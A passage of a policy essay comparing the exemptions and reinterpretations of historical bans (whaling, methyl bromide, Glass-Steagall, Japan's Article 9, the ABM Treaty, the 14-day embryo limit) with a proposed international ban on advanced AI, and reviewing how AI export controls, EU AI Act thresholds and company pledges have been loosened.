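The same treaty has a research exemption with no end date, which lets laboratories use small amounts of most controlled substances. Use under this exemption has stayed small. Japan used 7.9 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride this way in 2025, compared with a baseline of nearly 75,000 tonnes for all uses, both weighted by damage to ozone. Laboratories need little of a substance for testing or measurement, so the exemption gives little cover for industrial-scale use.

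### Who decides, how much and for how long

The four main exemptions differ in who grants them, whether they have a limit, whether they expire and what an outsider can do about them.

| Exemption | Who grants it | Limit | Expiry | Outside challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling for science | The whalers' own government | Whatever that government chooses | None in the treaty | Scientists can comment. Another member can sue, but only if both accept the court's jurisdiction |
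| Protective biological research | Each government, for itself | No figure, but quantities need a peaceful justification | None | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| Critical uses of methyl bromide | The members together, on expert advice | Tonnes for each country and use | Annual | Experts can recommend less, and members can refuse |
| Quarantine uses of methyl bromide | Each government, for itself | None | None | Members can question the figures but cannot refuse the use |

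The critical-use exemption, which shrank the most, differs from the others in every column, so these cases cannot show which feature mattered most. They are also a small selection, chosen partly for their contrasts. But expiry probably explains much of the reduction, because it changes what happens when nobody acts. A critical use ended unless its supporters won a new decision. Opponents of scientific whaling had to win a decision to stop it, which took them 28 years from the start of the moratorium.

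A limit alone would have been less effective, because a country that sets its own limit can also raise it, as Japan did for its whaling programmes. A right of challenge also has little effect if the country being challenged can withdraw its consent, as Japan did. Independent approval can become lax if the approving body depends on applicants for information. The methyl bromide committee reduced this risk by assessing requests from many countries against common criteria, so it could ask why a grower in one country still needed the gas when growers elsewhere had stopped using it.

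### What an AI exemption would have in common with these

A research exemption in an AI ban would be even easier to claim than the whaling one. Training a new AI model nearly always involves testing an idea and measuring the result, so almost any developer could truthfully call it research, whereas whalers have to explain why killing a whale is science. The exemption would need a test like the court's for whether the research justified the scale of the activity.

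A laboratory might ask to train a model with five times the permitted compute to study how AI systems deceive their overseers. Officials could ask why it needs five times the limit rather than two, and whether it could study an existing model instead. They could also check whether it used all the compute it requested, when the project would end and what it had published. The laboratory could still qualify for the exemption if it planned to sell the model as a coding assistant, but the research on deception alone would have to justify the model's full size.

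The critical-use procedure would also transfer fairly well, because officials can measure compute much as they measure gas in tonnes. Governments could nominate projects once a year, experts could compare the requests, and members could approve a stated amount of compute for each project. Scher and colleagues already propose letting international officials authorise exempt activities, which is better than letting each government approve its own. Each approval should also lapse unless members renew it.

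A defence exemption would be closer to the biological weapons case. A military laboratory might build a system that can hack into power stations to learn how to protect them, and the same system could attack another country's. The laboratory would also have good reasons to keep its results secret. ControlAI's draft avoids much of this problem by applying the ban to the Crown. A treaty that excluded military AI entirely, as the EU AI Act does, would let each government decide what counted as military, with even less outside oversight than for quarantine fumigation.

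An exempt AI programme could also preserve the means of leaving the ban, as Japan's whaling programmes did. It would keep large chip clusters running and give engineers practice in training models above the limit. A government that later withdrew could start at once, without first having to recruit people and assemble hardware. Members could reduce this risk by placing exempt projects in shared facilities abroad, though few governments would agree to do their defence research there.

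### Where the likeness fails

The methyl bromide exemption could start large and shrink over twenty years because the damage accumulated gradually. The extra gas released in 2005 slowed the ozone layer's recovery but could not destroy the layer by itself. Supporters of an AI ban fear that a single system could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, members could not safely approve many large projects at first and tighten the rules later.

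Methyl bromide users had reason to want less of the gas as substitutes improved. AI researchers may want more compute as their results improve, because success with one model gives them a reason to train a larger one. A committee reviewing exemptions each year would then have to resist growing requests, which the methyl bromide committee rarely had to do.

A limit in tonnes also protects about as well over time, because a tonne of methyl bromide does about as much damage in 2025 as it did in 2005. The same amount of compute, however, produces more capable models as methods improve, so an exemption fixed at five times the general limit would grow more dangerous each year unless members lowered both numbers. Slow procedures would make this worse. The whaling case took nearly four years from Australia's application to the judgment. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds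 each year, an AI developer could match the disputed model with about a sixty-fifth of the compute by the time a court ruled.

The greatest difference is that people can copy a trained model. An annual limit on the gas growers use or the whales whalers kill also limits the total effect, because each tonne or whale can be used only once. One exempt training run could produce a model that thousands of people use for years, for purposes the members never approved. Biological agents are more like models, because they can reproduce and someone can take them out of a laboratory. But copying a model takes no biological skill, and a thief can send the copy abroad in minutes.

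Expiry would therefore have to apply to the model as well as to the permission to train it. Members could require the laboratory to keep the model in a guarded data centre, run only the approved experiments and delete the model when the project ended. They could also restrict what the laboratory published, since another developer might use a new training method without seeing the model. Inspectors could watch the laboratory delete its files, but they would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy. The methyl bromide panel has a similar problem with old stocks that nobody has to report, which it thinks may amount to about 1,000 tonnes, but those stocks at least shrink with use.

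## Old bans whose meaning was changed

Drafters write exemptions into a ban deliberately, so its defenders know where to watch. But officials can also change what an ordinary word in the text means, and the defenders may not notice until someone has acted on the new meaning. Officials reinterpreted a US banking law and Japan's constitution in this way. American officials tried to do the same with a missile defence treaty, but Congress stopped them. A limit on how long scientists may grow human embryos has kept its meaning, but it came under pressure once they were able to grow embryos for that long.

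### Two words in a banking law

In the 1920s, large American banks owned companies that sold shares and bonds to the public. After the crash of 1929, Congress separated banking from this business in four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, known as the Glass-Steagall Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* quotes the law's stated aim, "to prevent the undue diversion of funds into speculative operations".

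Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting or dealing in securities. (An underwriter buys newly issued shares or bonds and resells them to investors.) Senator Carter Glass had wanted to abolish such affiliates, so "principally" was a compromise. Congress kept the word in section 20 but removed it from section 21 after a senator pointed out that some investment houses did so many kinds of business that nobody could be sure which was the main one. This history comes from *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

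For about fifty years the word made little difference. Banks had closed or sold their affiliates, and William Proxmire, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out in a 1987 letter to the Federal Reserve that none had tried to keep one by arguing that underwriting was only a sideline. By then, several banks were making that argument to the Federal Reserve Board, which applied the section.

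The Board agreed with the banks in a series of rulings, which the Federal Reserve's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) later summarised. The Board decided that "securities" in section 20 did not include government bonds, because banks could already trade those themselves. It took "principally" to mean "substantially", which was stricter than the banks' suggestion of anything up to half the business. It measured an affiliate's business by revenue, ruled that 5 to 10 per cent was not substantial, and initially set the limit at 5 per cent.

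| Date | What the Board decided | Limit on revenue from restricted securities |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | One bank's affiliate could place short-term company debt with investors | Under 5% was lawful |
| April 1987 | Three banking groups could underwrite and deal in three kinds of restricted securities | 5% |
| 1989 | Five groups could deal in all company bonds and shares | 10% from September |
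| January 1993 | Affiliates could adjust their figures for changes in interest rates | 10%, adjusted |
| December 1996 | The limit had been too strict | 25% from March 1997 |

Suppose an affiliate earned $100 million from government bonds and other unrestricted business. It could earn about $5.3 million from restricted securities under the first limit, $11.1 million under the second and $33.3 million under the third. A bank could also raise these amounts by moving more of its government bond trading into the affiliate, because revenue from that trading added to the total but did not count as restricted.

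The Federal Reserve's caution made the early steps look small. It made the affiliates wait a year before dealing in shares so that they could build up their management and controls. By 1996 the Board could cite nine years of supervision as evidence that the old limit was unnecessary. It also argued that the limit had become tighter by accident. Riskier securities paid higher fees and brokerage commissions had fallen, so an affiliate doing the same mix of work would report a larger share of its revenue from restricted work. None of the opponents disputed this, though some objected that a quarter of a company's business must be substantial. The Board replied that the other three-quarters would still be something else. It maintained that it had revisited only the percentage, not the meaning of "engaged principally".

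The limit did restrain the banks while it lasted. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*, the busiest affiliates were close to the 10 per cent limit, which may have kept them from expanding into shares. The Board also refused requests to raise the limit to 50 per cent. It acknowledged that it could not abolish a limit Congress had set, even if underwriting posed little risk to banks.

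Many people objected. Proxmire told the Board that only Congress could make such a change, even though he favoured it. Two of the five Board members voted against the April 1987 orders. Congress imposed a moratorium that summer but let it expire the following March. The securities firms' trade association sued, and in February 1988 the appeals court upheld the orders. The judges acknowledged that the Board was partly removing the separation between the two kinds of banking, but they found the Act's wording ambiguous and deferred to the Board's interpretation because it was reasonable. They also found no basis in the Act for one of the Board's safeguards, a cap on each affiliate's market share, and struck it down, so the lawsuit left the ban weaker than the Board's orders had.

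In 1998 the Board let Travelers, an insurance and securities group, buy the banking group Citicorp under an exemption that gave new owners of banks two to five years to sell any forbidden businesses. Congress then had to change the law or let regulators break up one of the world's largest financial companies. In November 1999 it repealed section 20, along with section 32, which had stopped banks and securities firms from sharing directors.

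The drafts of an AI ban contain similar words of degree, such as "greatly accelerate" and "material improvement". American courts are now less likely to accept an agency's interpretation of such words, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine of deference behind the 1988 ruling. But Congress can still explicitly give an agency the power to define a term, and a bill that created a Department of Artificial Intelligence might well do so.

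### Article 9 of Japan's constitution

In Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution, the Japanese people renounce war and promise never to maintain armed forces or other "war potential". In practice the cabinet decides what this means, on the advice of a small office of government lawyers called the Cabinet Legislation Bureau. The courts can overrule the cabinet but have mostly declined to. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that Japan had a right to defend itself, and that judges should leave such highly political questions to the government and parliament unless a measure was clearly unconstitutional.

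When the Korean War began in 1950, the American general governing occupied Japan told the Japanese government to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, who trained with American military equipment. In 1952 this became the National Safety Force. The government argued that it was not "war potential" because it could not fight a modern war. In 1954 parliament created the Self-Defense Forces, an army, navy and air force in all but name. These plainly could fight a modern war, so the government changed its argument and said that Article 9 allowed the minimum force needed for self-defence.

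In 1972 the government stated that this reading did not allow Japan to use force to defend another country, which international lawyers call collective self-defence. That limit held for 42 years. Japanese troops joined UN peacekeeping missions from 1992 and went to Iraq in 2004, but under rules meant to keep them out of combat.

In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe appointed a diplomat who favoured collective self-defence to head the Legislation Bureau, breaking with the custom of promoting one of its own lawyers. In May 2014 the government released an advisory panel's report on the history of Article 9 and how to interpret it (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2014). On 1 July ministers adopted a new interpretation in the *Cabinet Decision on Development of Seamless Security Legislation* (Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet, 2014).

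The change kept the three-condition structure, as a side-by-side comparison by Japan's Ministry of Defense shows. Previously, Japan could use force only if someone attacked it, it had no other suitable means of responding, and it used no more force than necessary. The new first condition also covers an attack on a country with close ties to Japan, if that attack threatens Japan's survival and poses a clear danger to the Japanese people's basic rights. The other two conditions remained almost the same.

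Ministers could therefore present the decision as an adjustment. The decision's title does not mention collective self-defence, and its text does not dwell on it. The Tokyo Foundation attributes this partly to opposition from the public and from New Komeito, the junior party in Abe's coalition. The American think tank CNAS (2014) expected little practical change in the near term. Gaens (2014), a researcher in Finland, thought the step looked minor but could worsen an arms race in Asia over time. Wakefield and Martin wrote a rebuttal when two American analysts accused critics of believing myths about the change.

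In September 2015, despite large protests, parliament passed laws to implement the cabinet's decision. *Japan's strategic trajectory and collective self-defence* (2017) explains that Japan could now use force without being under attack itself, for the first time since the Second World War. The decision's title did not convey the size of this change.

Several limits have survived. Abe rejected his panel's broader view that Article 9 did not restrict Japan's part in UN military action. By the end of 2025 no government had used the 2014 power, and the Self-Defense Forces had never killed anyone in combat. But the new condition is open to interpretation. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could meet this condition by threatening Japan's survival, which caused a serious dispute with China.

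As of December 2026, the text of Article 9 is unchanged. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum. These requirements protected the text, but they also gave governments a reason to change its interpretation instead. The 1972 limit lasted while the government's lawyers defended it, and the government dropped it soon after a prime minister chose a different chief lawyer. Under an AI ban, appointments to the body that interprets the rules could matter as much as the amendment procedure.

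### The missile treaty that Congress defended

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers.

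In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), a research programme on missile defence that included lasers in space. His officials reinterpreted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty using a statement attached to it, which provided that the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss how to limit any new defences based on "other physical principles". Under the traditional, narrow interpretation, Article V's ban on space-based defences covered all technologies, and the statement concerned only new systems at the permitted fixed sites. Under the broad interpretation, Article V covered only the technology of 1972, so the United States could develop and test lasers in space as long as it did not deploy them.

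Reagan's national security adviser announced the broad interpretation in a television interview on 6 October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that the Soviet government objected, as did many European allies and Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator. Later that month Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise in which the administration would keep its programme within the narrow interpretation, though it considered the broad one fully justified.

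The change looked harmless because no test depended on it yet, but once people had accepted the principle, the administration could have used it later without another debate. An internal paper that the US State Department has since published concluded that the traditional interpretation was enough for the whole planned programme, worth $26 billion over five years. It also warned that the United States might not gain from a reading based on isolated sentences. The United States wanted to hold the Soviet Union to the treaty over a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and a loose approach to the text would make that harder.

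By early 1987 some officials wanted to do that. The general in charge of the programme told senators that its work for 1987 and 1988 still fitted the narrow interpretation, but warned that delaying the move to the broad one would be costly (Los Angeles Times, *Delay in Broadening ABM Pact Costly, SDI Chief Says*).

The president's lawyers could interpret the treaty, but the Senate had approved it in 1972 and Congress controlled the funding. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record of the original debate and concluded in March 1987 that senators had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" that they were banning such development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. He accused Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, of leaving out key testimony. Sofaer answered in May with a longer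 study. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that he defended the broad interpretation but conceded that some officials had implied the narrow one to the Senate in 1972.

*ABM Treaty Interpretation*, by minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, claimed that the narrow interpretation would restrain only the United States, because the Soviet Union had always considered such tests lawful for itself. But an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) had already objected, on constitutional grounds, that a reinterpretation amounting to an amendment should need the Senate's consent, as an amendment would.

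Nunn did not have to win the legal argument, because Congress controlled the programme's funding. His committee added a restriction to the annual defence bill, and after months of obstruction by Republican senators, Congress passed a version in late 1987 that funded only tests that fitted the narrow interpretation. It renewed such limits in later years. When the Senate approved another arms treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the president could not depart from the shared understanding of that treaty at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* describes a further law requiring any amendment of the ABM Treaty to go through the full treaty process.

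The treaty ended anyway. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. Defenders of the treaty had blocked attempts to reinterpret it for more than sixteen years, although for some of that time the technology was too immature to need a looser reading. Bush therefore had to withdraw formally and defend the decision in public.

Legislators could copy the Senate's 1988 condition by attaching an agreed interpretation to their vote approving an AI treaty. Nunn's strongest leverage, the missile programme's dependence on money from Congress, would be harder to copy because private companies pay for most AI development. A legislature could withhold government contracts or the budget of the agency that grants exemptions, but this would put less pressure on a company with plenty of investors.

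### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law forbids researchers from keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that comes first. The streak is a faint line of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis of the body. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, Parliament adopted it in 1990, and many other countries followed. Warnock wanted a number that was easy to enforce. "Everyone can count up to 14," she said (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

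For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists. The American law professor Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* that nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days. Researchers now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it, according to a briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body.

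Proposals to extend the limit soon followed. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers removed research beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended in late 2024 that it be allowed to approve individual projects up to 28 days, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a maximum of 30 days, with an enforceable time limit for each project. This would let scientists study more of how the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes. Greely would allow research through the first four or five weeks, because scientists can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos from that period.

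Supporters of an extension expect better fertility treatment and fewer miscarriages. Anna Smajdor, a professor of ethics in Oslo, doubts these benefits and suggests that the original limit may only ever have been a symbol to reassure the public. She notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists began asking for an extension once passing 14 days seemed feasible. Her challenge is fair, but it doesn't show that an extension would be wrong, since scientists had less to gain from one before they could use it.

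The limit itself has not eroded, and was still 14 days in early December 2026. The HFEA can license and inspect research but cannot change the limit, so supporters of an extension have to persuade Parliament. They are asking it to change the law openly, after public consultation, which is how a ban is supposed to be loosened.

Embryo models, a less visible problem, are structures that scientists make from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. Some resemble an embryo of about 14 days. On the usual reading, Britain's law does not cover them, so the 14-day limit does not apply, however far they develop. By contrast, Australia's regulator decided in 2021 that one kind of model met the legal definition of an embryo. *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* contrasts embryo models with the 14-day rule, on which the arguments are already well known. *What are the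 morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) reports that Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for this research.

British courts have closed a similar gap before. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, so in November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling, because the Act's purpose was to regulate all live human embryos and its drafters could not have foreseen the new method. Reinterpretation can weaken a ban, but it can also strengthen one if judges look to its purpose.

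A ban that covered only superintelligence would resemble the 14-day limit in its early years. Companies could easily accept it while they were unable to build such a system, and its apparent success would be little evidence of how they would behave once they could. The MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would restrain companies from the first day. It would be harder to adopt, but governments would soon learn whether they could enforce it.

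### The bans that people remember

These four cases cannot show how often bans erode, because people remember bans that failed, especially if a disaster followed. Critics present the repeal of Glass-Steagall as a "morality tale" in which deregulation led directly to the financial crisis (Brookings, 2016). Without the 2008 crisis, few people outside banking would know what section 20 was.

If writers remember bans that eroded more often than bans that held, they can badly overestimate how often bans erode. Suppose 20 of 100 bans erode, and writers remember 16 of those but only 8 of the 80 that hold. They may conclude that two-thirds of bans erode, when the true share is one-fifth.

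A better method is to choose the rules first and then find out what happened to them. Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) starts with a random sample of 234 treaties, but it covers how governments design treaties, including the provisions for withdrawal and for settling disputes, rather than how officials later change their meaning. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counts roughly 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, but that count leaves out governments that stay in a treaty and reinterpret it.

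In studies of durability, an eroded rule can count as a success. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions lasted only 19 years on average. By that measure Japan's is exceptionally durable, although its army has grown from a police reserve into one of the best equipped in Asia. They also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are fairly easy to amend. A ban that nobody can amend may similarly break sooner, or governments may reinterpret it, as Japan's did.

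Steven Hoffman and colleagues instead reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects. Their 2022 paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, found that trade and finance treaties were the main exceptions and that enforcement mechanisms seemed to help. This result does not give a rate of erosion either, because a treaty that never worked has not eroded.

Some bans have kept their central rule even where countries disputed its limits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbade nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its three original members, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, stopped such tests. The treaty also forbade underground tests that spread radioactive debris across borders. Some American and Soviet tests leaked, and each government complained about the other's leaks without abandoning the treaty. The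 leaks weakened the rule on underground tests in practice but not the ban on atmospheric tests.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that could enter orbit but would come down before completing one, and the United States accepted that this did not break the treaty. This interpretation was generous, but no country has been caught keeping a nuclear weapon in orbit since.

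A third example is the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban still allows lasers that dazzle temporarily or guide bombs, so a manufacturer could try to describe a blinding weapon as a dazzler. But armies have not adopted blinding lasers as a normal weapon.

In each of these cases, countries had good alternatives. They could test bombs underground, keep missiles on land or in submarines, and use other lasers. An atmospheric explosion would also have been very hard to hide. A company under an AI ban might have no legal product nearly as valuable as the forbidden one, so these successes may be poor evidence of how well such a ban would hold. Banks and missile defence planners also badly wanted what the rules prohibited, so the first and third cases are closer comparisons in this respect.

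### Whether reinterpretation was the cause

Even when a ban was reinterpreted before it ended, the new interpretation may not have caused it to end. A change in what people wanted may have caused both.

Senate opinion had already shifted in the banking case. Senators voted in 1984 to allow most of what the Federal Reserve approved three years later, and in 1988 they voted 94 to 2 to repeal much of the Act. The House of Representatives did not agree, but the Board's rulings let the banks go ahead without its approval.

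Scholars disagree about how much the rulings mattered. The law professor Paul Mahoney argues that high inflation and new financial products had made Glass-Steagall ineffective before 1999. Arthur Wilmarth disputes this in *Was Glass-Steagall’s Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). He agrees that market pressure was serious but thinks regulators chose to yield. His best example concerns section 21, which barred companies other than banks from taking deposits. From the 1970s, money market funds let customers withdraw cash on demand and write cheques. The Justice Department decided that these accounts were investments rather than deposits, and the funds grew from $3 billion in 1977 to $235 billion in 1982. Wilmarth argues that officials could have forbidden the funds and relaxed the limits on bank interest rates that had made them attractive.

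The two accounts are compatible. Market pressure and a sympathetic Senate made some loosening likely, while the rulings affected when it came and how hard it was to reverse. In 1996 the securities industry predicted that banks with a 25 per cent limit would lose interest in new legislation. Instead, securities firms and insurers joined the banks in lobbying for repeal, and Citigroup, formed by the Travelers merger, led the final campaign. Suárez and Kolodny (2011) likewise argue in *Paving the Road to “Too Big to Fail”* that policy outcomes depend heavily on whether businesses are united or divided.

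The Japanese government adopted the new interpretation even though polls in 2014 found more people against it than for it. The year before, Abe had suggested making the constitution easier to amend, but gave up for lack of support. He was therefore unlikely to get the same change by amendment, and without the reinterpretation it probably would not have happened. The earlier steps may also have changed opinion. In a 2015 government survey, more than nine in ten people said they had a good impression of the Self-Defense Forces, whose existence many Japanese had once considered illegal. The forces' rescue work after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami probably explains some of that approval.

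The missile treaty is the best evidence that officials cannot reinterpret a ban whenever they want. Reagan's lawyers had a detailed argument and the backing of a popular president, but Congress had not changed its mind. For embryo research, the technology came first. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that most of the 70 participants in a British public dialogue supported some extension or change to the 14-day limit. A group that small cannot show whether public opinion had moved or had always been open to longer research.

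One test of a reinterpretation is whether it could have passed as an open amendment at the time. If it could have, it may only have spared a legislature the work of amending the law. But the Federal Reserve's 1987 change would probably have failed in the House, and Abe's 2014 change in a referendum.

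## What has happened to AI rules and pledges so far

Governments and companies have been changing limits on AI since 2022. These limits are a closer comparison than banking or whaling, because a ban on general AI would involve the same technology and face the same commercial pressure. But none of them is such a ban, most are less than five years old, and a company can rewrite its own pledge without anyone else's consent. They are therefore better evidence of how people loosen limits on AI than of how long a treaty would last.

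### A repeal that nobody could miss

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to report the results of safety tests and how they protected the model from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. Three days later he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The reporting duty ended completely, so this was a greater loss than most of the changes described below. But it was clear when the duty had ended and who had ended it, so other lawmakers could respond. California passed its own transparency law for large AI developers that September.

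### Chips built to fit under a limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling the most powerful AI chips to China, and it normally refused one. The rule covered chips that had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

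Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similar version of the faster H100, called the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute slightly exceeds the MIRI draft's limit. Nvidia had broken no rule. Analysts and journalists noticed the new chips immediately, but the department took a year to respond. In October 2023 it dropped the data-exchange condition, explaining that chips just below the old limit could still train advanced AI.

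The revised rule also introduced lower limits that depended on a chip's performance relative to its area. For a large chip, the lowest was 2,400. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was slow at calculation but had more and faster memory than the H100, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. Officials had written the limit mainly with training in mind, shortly before developers began to get large gains from having models do more computation before answering.

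In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit and enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The Commerce Department did not require export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip until April 2025.

By then another administration was in office, and it soon changed course. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 per cent. He said the deal excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

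The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences to export such chips to China by default. It began to consider applications case by case if the chips scored below 21,000 and stayed under a limit on memory speed. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, and could send China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers.

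The limit of 4,800 did not change, so a reader who checked only that number would have concluded that the controls were intact. Officials had loosened them through licences, which work like exemptions. Their argument would also support further loosening, because "fourth-best" ranks a chip against whatever Nvidia sells at the time. Each new generation of chips makes the previous one look safer to export, even though the older chips perform the same.

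Democratic senators and former officials objected at once but could not stop the sales. The Chinese government did more to limit them in the short term by discouraging companies from buying the H20 and at first holding up imports of the H200. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was still urging the United States to maintain export controls while it sought an agreement with China on AI safety (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

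### The EU AI Act's exclusions and compute thresholds

Legislators widened the exclusions in the European Union's AI Act before it became law in August 2024. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The final text excludes those used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private company. Governments justified the addition by citing EU treaties, which make national security the responsibility of each member state. Civil liberties groups objected during the negotiations that a government could describe much of its surveillance as national security.

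The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a police force uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies. But a general model can serve an army and a bank at the same time, and each government decides which uses concern its security.

Legislators also added an exclusion for AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This is narrower than the whaling exemption, which let Japan have mixed motives and sell the meat. A broader clause excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could argue that this clause covered the model. The US ban bill would close that gap by applying to internal use.

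The Act was not yet in force, so none of this was erosion. Its rules for general-purpose models are a better test. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can change this threshold or designate a model below it because of the model's capabilities. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose such a risk.

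The 10^25 FLOP threshold has not changed, but it is subject to drift, because better methods make the models below it more capable. Companies also use more compute each year, so the threshold covers far more models than it did in 2024. Drift would matter more under a ban, because developers could not cross the threshold and would be pushed to get the most out of the compute below it.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which companies count as providers of an AI model. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission's April draft had proposed a fixed amount. Officials wanted to spare the many small firms that make minor adjustments, and acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach the new threshold.

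A threshold set relative to the compute used to train the original model rises with that compute. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add almost 10^25 of its own without becoming a provider. That is nearly ten times the largest training run the MIRI draft would allow. If the original had taken 3 × 10^26, the second company could add ten times as much. The original developer would still have duties for its own version, but it might know little about what the second company had added. Few people outside the industry and its lawyers discussed this change, although it may matter more in the long run than some that made headlines.

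### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, were to follow a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, saying that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

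The Commission wanted the rules to start once the standards were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. Legislators preferred fixed dates, so the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Fixed dates protect better against erosion, because nobody can postpone the rules by being slow to finish a standard. But the first delay sets a precedent, and companies that expect another have less reason to prepare.

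The delay will still exempt some systems after it ends. For a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect, the Act generally applies only if the developer later significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

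This change was made openly. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the wider package when the Commission announced it, and legislators voted on the change in public. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by prohibiting AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, and it left in place the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Two pledges about war

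Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January the company published a rewritten policy. Users were still not allowed to harm people or "develop or use weapons", but the policy no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply.

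*The Intercept*, an American news site, noticed the change within two days. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency to secure important software. In June 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

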